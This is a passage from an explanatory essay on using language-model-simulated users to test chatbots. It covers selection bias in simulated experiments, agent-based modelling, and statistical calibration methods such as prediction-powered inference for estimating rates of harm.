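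Suppose athletes are hard to please and rate the general coach 6 out of 10, while inactive people rate it 8. The technical coach is slightly better, and everyone rates it half a point higher. Suppose the simulator plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach but only 20% with the general coach. The table shows the average rating each coach would get from each mix of users.

| | 80% athletes | 20% athletes |
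|---|---|---|
| technical coach | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| general coach | 6.4 | 7.6 |

A fair comparison stays within a column, and in both columns the technical coach scores 0.5 higher. But the simulation compares the technical coach's 6.9 with the general coach's 7.6 from the other column, so the technical coach appears to be 0.7 worse.

### Why randomisation doesn't help

In a real experiment, researchers assign people to coaches at random, so a person's coach reveals nothing about that person. But language models learn from text about a world where people mostly choose their own coaches, so someone who talks to a technical coach is more likely to be an athlete. A model simulating a user therefore infers who the user is from the coach in the conversation, even if the coach was assigned at random.

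Lin and colleagues express this with four quantities. L is the profile, A is the treatment (here, the coach), X stands for the traits that the profile leaves open, and Y is the outcome. For a finite number of possible traits, the average outcome in a real randomised experiment is

Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | L)

and in the simulated one it is

Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L)

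The first factor is how a person with traits x responds to treatment a, and the second is how common such people are. The formulas differ only in the second factor. In the real experiment, the mix of people is the same for both treatments. In the simulated one it depends on the treatment, as it does in an observational study, where researchers compare people who chose different treatments. The effect in the simulation is then

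observed effect = true effect + selection bias

In the example, this is −0.7 = 0.5 − 1.2. The bias can have either sign, so it can exaggerate a real effect, hide it or reverse it.

This is a failure of internal validity, so even someone who only wanted to know how simulated people respond to the coaches would get the wrong answer. The problem is smaller when the outcome is the chatbot's reply to a fixed message, as when Mock and colleagues copied a conversation and changed only the teenager's next response. It is most serious when the simulated person reports the outcome, for example by rating the chatbot or saying whether they will take their tablets.

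### Detecting the change and reducing it

To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. A conversation about exercise can't change someone's race or citizenship. If simulated users of the two coaches answer such questions differently, the simulator is playing different people. The researchers measure the difference as

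D = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

where z runs over the possible answers. If 80% of the technical coach's users and 20% of the general coach's users say that they trained regularly last year, D is 0.6. The researchers put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

Lin and colleagues tested six simulators in three settings. In one, simulated people read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then gave their own view. In the other two, a chatbot recommended a book or a film and described it favourably or unfavourably. In most cases, answers to the negative control questions differed between the treatments. Two of the weaker models showed little difference in the film setting, and Lin and colleagues suspect that better models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be in a given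 conversation. If so, better models are unlikely to solve the problem. But one of the two weaker models, GPT-OSS-20B, often refused to answer the control questions, which could also have hidden a difference.

Some controls are more convincing than others. Those in the immigration survey included views on climate change and terrorism, but a statement about border security could also shift real people's views on terrorism. Differences in race or citizenship are much better evidence that the simulator has switched to another person.

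The remedy is to fill in the missing traits and keep them fixed. After a trial conversation with each coach, the researchers ask the simulated user a relevant question, such as how often he exercises. They pick one of the answers at random, add it to the profile, and run both conversations again from the start. They repeat this with further questions until the negative controls are similar enough.

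This reduced the differences for many of the simulators, though hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. In the survey, however, adding region, income, education and marital status initially made the differences larger for several models, while questions closely related to immigration made them smaller. A developer who adds demographic facts to patient profiles could therefore make a simulated experiment worse. For a test of warnings about stopping a medicine, it would be better to specify whether the patient has side effects or has stopped a medicine before.

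The estimated effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled. That is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the settled effects with those in real people.

### Adding and removing parts of an agent

Marchionni and Ylikoski's advice to vary a model's assumptions also applies to agents run by a language model. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins begin with a minimal agent run by GPT-4o and add components only when it fails to reproduce a known human result.

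The first result comes from a human experiment in which people entrusted more money to those who had paid to punish someone else's selfishness, and these punishers proved more trustworthy. The minimal agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. Giving the agents different personalities produced both punishers and non-punishers, but other agents trusted them equally. Agents sent punishers more money, by 22%, only when they were also prompted to consider what their partner was thinking. Punishers were more trustworthy even without that prompt, so that part of the result depended on the personalities.

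The second result comes from a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In some rounds, players could gossip about each other, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone. Cross and colleagues list six patterns in the human data, such as contributions falling over time when players can do neither. The agents from the first study reproduced three of the six. Prompting them to think about long-term earnings raised this to five, while prompting them to consider their emotions made the match worse. With the earnings prompt, the agents' contributions in the gossip condition stayed flat, whereas people's fell.

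This helps to decide between rival generators, because the researchers tested the strategic and emotional agents against the same six patterns and one clearly did better. However, they added the earnings prompt after seeing which patterns were missing, and telling agents to think about earnings comes close to writing selfishness in by hand. The components are also necessary only for GPT-4o. A model that varied its behaviour without being given personalities might not need them, and we would learn nothing new about people from that.

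The new predictions are therefore the most valuable part. In the simulation, 64.8% of agents punished selfishness when others would find out and 48.9% when nobody would. The size of this drop is a better test than its direction, because earlier research already suggested that people behave better when observed. An experiment with people could show that the predicted size is wrong, but Cross and colleagues had not yet run one.

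### Rules in words

In Schelling's model, a researcher can raise the threshold in the rule for moving from a third of the neighbours to a half. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, try to give researchers the same control over language-model agents. Their method, RePair, adds one sentence to every agent's profile and compares the result with an otherwise identical simulation without it. They repeat the comparison with different models and wordings of the rule.

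They used one simulation to test four explanations of why white households leave a residential block faster. The block has 32 homes, and white and Black households decide every six months whether to move.

| Rule added to every household | White households leaving per half-year | Black households leaving per half-year | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| dislikes being in the minority | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
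| dislikes living beside other groups | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
| likes living among its own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| expects similar neighbours to leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |

All four rules widen the gap, so a wider gap can't show which one is right, but their other effects differ. Liking one's own group hardly changes how many Black households leave, while the other three rules increase the number considerably. Households that expect their neighbours to leave also move earlier, in period 7.1 on average instead of 10.6. A historian with records of who moved and when could use such differences to choose between the explanations. RePair can show which data would help with that choice, but it doesn't make the choice itself.

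The method also reveals when a rule works for the wrong reason. In a game with changing partners, agents told that they tend to do what people around them do contributed more money. The increase was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what others contributed, so cooperation spreading by imitation can't have caused it. In another simulation, a rule that made agents more willing to punish led to 15.6 more punishments per game, but agents contributed slightly less often. In the human experiment that inspired this simulation, the chance to punish had kept contributions high.

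The results still depended on how the profiles were worded and ordered. The researchers wrote 26 versions of a sentence expressing dislike of unequal outcomes, and half of them moved the agents' contribution rate in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Moving another rule from the end of the profile to near the beginning removed about two-thirds of its effect. A researcher who tested only one sentence in one position could easily mistake an effect of wording or placement for a finding about human nature. Liu and colleagues say their method can help screen explanations but doesn't replace evidence from people.

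### Choosing between rival explanations

Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, avoid some of these difficulties by not letting the language model play the agents at all. It writes the rules, a researcher reviews them, and an ordinary agent-based model runs them. Given a description of the segregation problem, their system produced a rule similar to Schelling's, in which a household moves if

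α · R + (1 − α) · V < H

R is the share of neighbours of the same race, V is the share of neighbouring plots that are empty, H is the household's preference for similar neighbours, and α sets the relative weight of R and V. The simulation produced segregated clusters, as Schelling's model does. Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced Schelling's model from its training data. Still, anyone can read the rule, see that it makes households more inclined to stay where more of the neighbouring plots are empty, which seems odd, and change it. If a language model had played the households, the same assumption could have affected every decision without anyone noticing.

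Even a readable rule needs evidence. When different mechanisms could generate the same pattern, Epstein's answer was to test them against data about individuals, and none of these methods does that on its own. But they can make the human study smaller and better targeted. Suppose people repeat the rumour about the tablet either because they trust the friend who told them or because it frightens them. Either reason could make it spread, but simulations might show that each calls for a different correction. If the reason is trust, a correction should work better when it comes from a friend, and if it is fear, a reassuring correction should work better, whoever sends it. The developer could then show each of a few hundred people one of four corrections, reassuring or neutral, from a friend or from the chatbot, and see which ones they pass on.

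## Correcting simulated results with human data

A few hundred human responses can also correct a simulated estimate of harm. To do this, the developer of the medical chatbot has to give some of the same cases to both real and simulated people and measure how much the results differ.

Hullman and colleagues call this approach statistical calibration and contrast it with two others. In validate-then-simulate, researchers trust a simulation in new settings because it has reproduced known human results. In simulate-then-validate, they use simulation only to choose what to test next, and base their conclusions on the human study that follows.

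### Why a partial check gives no guarantee

Simulated answers can simply replace human ones only if two conditions hold. Hullman and colleagues take these conditions from the econometric analysis that recommended collecting some human responses to every question under study.

The first is that the simulator's training data contain none of the relevant cases. Otherwise the simulator may pass the check from memory. This is hard to confirm, because few developers of leading models publish their training data. Researchers can avoid the problem by listing every case they care about and choosing at random which ones to put to people. The simulator's accuracy on that sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the cases.

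The second condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones leaves the result of the analysis unchanged. Even accurate answers can fail this condition if their errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. Suppose half of all patients are anxious, and 30% of anxious patients but only 10% of calm ones follow a piece of bad advice. A simulation in which 20% of both groups follow it matches the overall rate but shows no effect of anxiety. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

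The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives a similar example. A simulated survey might correctly reproduce how many households would charge their cars overnight for a cheaper tariff, but fail to separate the effect of the price from that of having a charger at home. The benchmark therefore offers eleven tests for researchers to choose from, depending on what they want to conclude.

Researchers could confirm the second condition by collecting the human answers, but then they would no longer need the simulated ones. A partial check still provides some evidence, since a simulator that fails it is probably worse than one that passes, but it doesn't show how large the error in the next result could be.

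### Choosing what to test next

Simulate-then-validate is less risky because the final decision rests on data from people. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve simulated studies for companies. In one, about 98% of simulated visitors to a professional network's website found the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. Many worried about identity verification and what would happen to their documents. Even if both percentages are wrong, the company could reasonably test a clearer privacy notice on real visitors before it redesigns the navigation.

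Simulations can still mislead researchers. In another of the studies, simulated clients read revised terms for hiring a firm. Revising the payment terms as well as the liability terms raised acceptance by 17 points when the simulator had personas and lowered it by 16 when it did not, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Since Cui's simulations produced so many false alarms, many safeguards that look promising in simulation will probably fail with people.

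Small effects are a particular problem for simulations. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations that correctly predicted the direction of ten out of twelve effects but missed two of the smaller ones. Most effects in social science are small, and changes to a chatbot's warnings may also have small effects. A human study can reveal that the simulation wrongly approved a safeguard, but the developer won't find out that it rejected a good one if rejected safeguards are never tested on people. The developer can estimate how often this happens by including a few rejected safeguards in the human study.

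### The basic correction

Calibration can produce an estimate with a known margin of error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, which was developed for predictions from any machine-learning system. Survey statisticians have long used its simplest version, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a consultation ends in a harmful decision, such as stopping a medicine the patient needs. People act out written cases, as Bean's participants did, so nobody is at risk. The figures in this example are invented. In 2,000 simulated cases, 12% end in a harmful decision. The developer also gives 200 other cases to both people and the simulator. People make a harmful decision in 21% of these, and simulated patients do so in 11%.

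In the paired cases, the simulated result is 10 points too low. Adding 10 points to the large simulation's result of 12% gives 22%.

To see why this works, let Y be the human result in a case (1 for a harmful decision, 0 otherwise) and f the simulated result. In every case, Y = f + (Y − f), so the average human result must equal the average simulated result plus the average difference. The developer estimates the first average from the N unpaired cases and the second from the n paired ones:

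corrected estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

If the simulator is too optimistic, f is too low in the first term and the difference in the second term is too high by the same amount. The error cancels on average, so the simulator does not have to be accurate. Any single estimate can still be off by chance.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions. First, the paired and unpaired cases must come from the same population, which the developer can ensure by choosing at random which cases to pair. Second, the simulator must be independent of the paired data. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the simulated patients match those 200 people and then uses the same people to calculate the correction, the correction will probably be too small. Third, the information the simulator needs must be available for every case,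 so that it works the same way on all of them.

The first two assumptions are largely untestable, so the developer has to design the study so that they hold. Even then, 22% is the rate among people acting out these cases, and applying it to patients at home requires other evidence that the two rates are similar.

### When simulation adds precision

The 200 people already provide an estimate, 21%, so the simulation is useful only if it makes the answer more precise. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, comes from

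SE² = σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n

where σ² is the variance. The second term usually matters more, because n is much smaller than N. It depends on ρ, the correlation between human and simulated results across cases:

σ²(Y − f) = σ²(Y) + σ²(f) − 2ρ σ(Y) σ(f)

In the example, people make a harmful decision in 42 of the paired cases and simulated patients in 22. If ρ is 0.5, the person also made a harmful decision in about 17 of those 22. If ρ is 0, the overlap is only about 5, the number expected by chance. In that case, subtracting the simulated results only adds noise, so the corrected estimate is worse than the one from people alone.

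The solution is to give the simulated data a weight λ between 0 and 1:

weighted estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average in unpaired cases − simulated average in paired cases)

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight that makes the standard error as small as possible, which is approximately

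λ = ρ σ(Y) / [σ(f) (1 + n/N)]

With ρ = 0.5, the weight is 0.59, and the estimate is 21% + 0.59 × (12% − 11%) = 21.6%. With no correlation, the weight is 0, so the loss disappears.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Correlation 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| basic correction | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| weighted correction | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The developer has to estimate the weight from the data, which loses some precision in a small study. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 pairs and 0.24 with 20.

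The simulation therefore needs to track human variation, meaning that it should make harmful decisions in the same cases as people do. A simulator that does this can help even if its overall rate of harm is 10 points too low, while one with exactly the right rate adds nothing if its harmful decisions fall in random cases.

### How large the gains are

With a correlation of 0.5, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 258 people, so the 2,000 simulated cases add as much precision as 58 more people would. More simulation would not help much, because even with unlimited simulated cases the estimate would only be as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) people, or 267 in this example.

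Real correlations may be lower. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), language models played particular human raters and rated how harmful chatbot replies were. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini. At those correlations, combining data from 200 people with unlimited simulation would give an estimate about as precise as one from 245 people using GPT-5, or 211 using GPT-4o Mini.

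Applications to human behaviour have found similar gains. Hullman and colleagues describe *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team, working with 100 human responses to each of two large surveys, found gains of up to 14%. Better simulators should produce larger gains, though people's inconsistency limits how much larger. Gains are usually larger when models label text, because people agree more about labels than about their own choices.

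Whether a gain of this size is worthwhile depends on prices. At SimulatorArena's prices, about 10 cents per simulated conversation and $5 per human one, the developer would pay about $220 for all the simulated conversations and save about $290 on people. Halving the number of unpaired cases would be a better bargain, since the remaining 1,000 would still save the developer from recruiting 52 people. The software *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) calculates how to divide a budget between people and simulations.

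### Human samples that are not random

The basic correction goes wrong if the people in the paired cases differ from those the developer wants to know about. Raters recruited online tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and some refuse to rate disturbing material. If the people who stay are less sensitive to harm, their ratings will make the chatbot look safer than it is, and the corrected results will have the same bias.

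Guerdan and colleagues address this with two models. One predicts a person's rating from the person's characteristics, the text, and the rating that a language model gave when playing that person. The other gives more weight to kinds of people and text that are too rare in the human sample. The estimate has the same form as the basic correction:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) in the sample

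The method is "doubly robust", meaning the estimate is valid if either model is good enough. Validity depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a small error in one can make up for a larger error in the other. The simulated rating is only one input to the first model, so a poor persona makes the prediction less accurate but does not by itself invalidate the estimate.

To test the method, they created samples with the wrong mix of raters and conversations and with ratings missing for systematic reasons. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so.

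| Method | Helpfulness ratings | Safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| simulated ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| weighted correction (PPI++) | 0% | 1% |
| a later refinement of it (RePPI) | 66% | 40% |
| best doubly robust version | 93% | 86% |

The weighted correction does so badly because it assumes random sampling, which the test deliberately violates. The table therefore shows the risk of poor recruitment, and the doubly robust method is clearly better under those conditions. But the doubly robust method's intervals were still too narrow for the safety ratings. The test was also partly artificial, since GPT-5 produced the "human" helpfulness ratings and most of the simulated safety ratings were human ratings with added errors.

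The method still assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text similarly in both populations. If the sample records age and education but not chronic illness, and ill people judge medical advice differently, neither model can correct for the difference.

### What benchmarks of survey answers show

Researchers have tested corrections most thoroughly on surveys. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a simulator as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On 961 older survey questions, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49. For a question on which people split 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

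A researcher can combine data from n people with such a simulator by counting its prediction as r extra respondents, making the result equivalent to n + r respondents. Unlike the correction, this method keeps some of the simulator's bias, and the researcher has to estimate r from similar questions. It helps most in very small studies. Adding 23 respondents to a study of 5 makes a big difference, but adding them to a study of 200 increases the sample by only about 12%.

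These are averages, and the tenth of questions that the best model predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error. Asking several models doesn't reveal which questions those are. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, and all sixteen models combined were only as informative as 25 respondents. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping full human samples for important individual questions and for populations with little presence online.

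Adding real answers helped much more than adding models. When the best model was given real results for half of the questions in a weekly poll, its estimates for the other half became as accurate as a sample of about 50 respondents, up from 31. When it was given the overall result for a question, its estimates for subgroups such as younger voters became as accurate as a sample of 163 members of the group, up from 27. A developer might similarly measure the overall rate of harm in people and use a simulator to estimate how it differs between groups, but nobody seems to have tested this.

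Kim and Cho (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. They had two models each answer questions about digital media use as about 8,000 personas, and compared the answers with a national survey. A correction based on 30% of the survey's respondents reduced the average error for groups of the same sex and age from 18.3 to 4.9 percentage points with Gemini, and from 15.1 to 4.4 with the Korean model EXAONE. But averaging those same respondents' answers, with no simulation, gave a smaller error of 3.6 points.

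A follow-up, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026), compared ten methods on samples of 50 to 800 people from the same survey. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method in which each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups, was as accurate with 100 people as simple averages were with about 400. None of the planned ways of adding the simulated answers reliably beat it. In an exploratory analysis, adding the simulated answers to the partial pooling model as another predictor did improve estimates for groups missing from the human sample. So the simulated answers contained some useful information, but they should be judged by whether they improve on a good analysis of the human data alone.

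Personas may not be necessary for estimates of this kind. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that asking a model what share of people would choose each option beat a panel of simulated respondents in all nine comparisons.

### Pairing conversations

A survey question is the same for everyone, but two conversations that begin with the same case soon diverge. If the simulated patient mentions that the headache came on suddenly and the real participant doesn't, by the third turn they are responding to different advice.

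The correction is still valid, because it requires only that the person and the simulator start from the same case, talk to the same version of the chatbot, and have their final decisions scored in the same way. But the divergence between their conversations lowers the correlation, which makes the simulation less useful. The developer can remove some of the randomness by running each case several times and using the average as the simulated result, as long as the unpaired cases are treated the same way. The developer can also show the person and the simulator the same advice and record only what each does next. That should raise the correlation, but it measures how people respond to bad advice and leaves out how often they get it.

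The developer might instead start from real conversations. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) simulates a counterpart to each real conversation, and a judge scores how similarly the two users behave. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but if the simulated user's profile comes from the conversation it is supposed to match, the simulator receives more information in the paired cases than in the unpaired ones, which have no such profile. The correction would then be wrong for the large simulation.

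### Rare and dangerous harms

If the true rate of harmful decisions is 0.5% instead of 21%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 people makes one. If none does, and 2% of the simulated cases end in harm in both samples, the basic correction gives 2% − 2% = 0%. But zero harmful decisions among 200 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few events.

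The simulator may also never produce the event. In *Marginal Fidelity*, 22.1% of real American respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no simulated respondents who had. The paper calls this "support collapse". If simulated patients never make a harmful decision, every f is zero and the corrected estimate is just the human average, which is still valid but gains nothing from the simulation.

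The developer can test people on a larger share of the cases that look dangerous. Hullman and colleagues describe a form of calibration in which cases have different but known chances of being given to people. In the example, 240 of the 2,000 simulated cases end in harm. The developer could give people 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,760, counting each case from the first group as 2.4 cases and each from the second as 17.6. This works well if people's harmful decisions fall mostly in the first group. If they don't, each harmful decision in the second group adds almost 0.9 percentage points to the estimated rate, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

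It often helps more to split the rate of harm into how often the chatbot gives bad advice and how often people follow it. If the chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of consultations, the developer would need about 20,000 participants for 200 of them to receive it. It is much cheaper to estimate the rate of bad advice from realistic simulated conversations and then show examples of the advice to 200 people to see how many would follow it.

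Some claims, such as that insulin is unnecessary, are too dangerous to test on patients. The developer can ask people what a fictional patient should do, but then the correction applies only to opinions about fictional patients. The developer can also measure the difference between people and simulation for a harmless false claim and assume it is the same for the insulin claim. This is validate-then-simulate again, applied to the correction instead of the simulation, and it is no more guaranteed to work than before.

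### Groups missing from the human sample

A correction can be valid for a whole population only if every kind of person in it has some chance of being in the human sample. If the 200 participants all write fluent English, they show nothing about how wrong the simulation is for patients who don't.

The simulation may not contain the missing group either. The personas in Kim's study were all at least 19 years old, but the survey's teenagers were between 10 and 19. The simulated "teens" were therefore all 19, and their answers matched those of real 19-year-olds far better than those of teenagers in general. A developer who wants to protect children can check for this before running the simulation by comparing the personas' ages with those of the chatbot's users.

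Kim also removed each group from the human sample in turn to test how well the different methods estimated the missing group's rate. Methods that start with a group's simulated rate and update it with human data from that group had no data for the update, so their error stayed the same whether the rest of the sample had 50 people or 800. Methods that learned the simulation's error from other groups could reduce the error, but only to the extent that the missing group differs from its simulation in the same way as the others do.

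### When a correction carries over to a new system

Developers change their chatbots often and would like to reuse a correction. They can do so if the average difference between people and simulation stays the same. For a new version of the chatbot, the error from using the old correction is

(change in the human rate) − (change in the simulated rate)

It is zero only if the update affects simulated patients as much as it affects people, and the developer usually wants to find out whether it does.

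Suppose the new version asks about symptoms before it gives advice. This helps only the real patients, who had been leaving out details. Their rate of harmful decisions falls from 21% to 13%, while the simulated rate stays at 12%. The old correction still gives 22%, so the developer concludes that the questions made no difference.

An old correction is safest when the update is unrelated to the ways simulated patients are unrealistic. A change in how the chatbot formats its answers for doctors might qualify, but a change in its questions, tone, warnings or length probably would not. A small set of new pairs can reveal a large shift in the correction. With 50 new pairs, and results as variable as in the example, the developer could detect a shift of about 11 points or more. The developer might therefore miss the problem with the symptom questions, where the difference between people and simulation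 shrinks by about 9 points.

If only the simulator changes, the human results remain valid, and the developer can rerun the 200 paired cases with the new simulator and calculate a new correction without recruiting anyone. But the developer has to know about the change, and companies that host models sometimes update them without much notice. If only the mix of users changes, the developer can reweight the correction, as long as it is stable within each kind of user. Suppose the simulation is 5 points too low for patients who ask once and 30 points too low for those who keep asking for reassurance. If 20% of patients keep asking, the correction is 10 points, and if their share rises to 50%, it is 17.5. With 200 pairs, though, the 30-point estimate would be based on only about 40 people.

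Some evidence suggests that corrections don't carry over well. Kim and Cho applied a correction from the 2024 survey to the 2025 one. It reduced the simulation's error, but simple alternatives such as reusing the previous year's human results did at least as well. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators trained on past conversations that were labelled afterwards, for instance by outcome. They prove that this standard training method produces a biased simulator, and that the variance of the resulting measurements can grow geometrically when the system under test changes. Simulators trained with their alternative method coped better with chatbot behaviour they had not seen.

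### Whether calibration avoids the dilemma

Grüne-Yanoff argued that the experiments needed to support an artificial society's rules would make the simulation unnecessary. Calibration faces a similar objection, because it requires human results of the kind the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the simulation's bias would be just as happy using those data alone.

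The human data would often be enough without the simulation. In the example, the sample of 200 people already gives a rate of around 21%, and adding the simulation reduces the standard error from 2.9 percentage points to 2.5. That improvement is unlikely to change a decision about a medical chatbot.

But calibration partly avoids the dilemma because it needs fewer people. Reaching a standard error of 2.5 points takes 200 people with the simulation and 258 without it. Needing 58 fewer people hardly matters when they are crowdworkers, but it might decide whether a study happens at all when they are patients with a rare disease, each of whom a nurse has to follow for six months. The reduction would grow quickly with better simulators. At a correlation of 0.9, which no study discussed here has come close to, 200 people could give the same precision as about 1,000 without the simulation.

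Calibration also requires less evidence than Grüne-Yanoff assumes in his dilemma. It requires only real patients' results in a random sample of the cases, not evidence that simulated patients make decisions for the same reasons as real ones. If the developer can't get human results for a particular harm, calibration can't supply the rate of that harm, however many patients the developer simulates.
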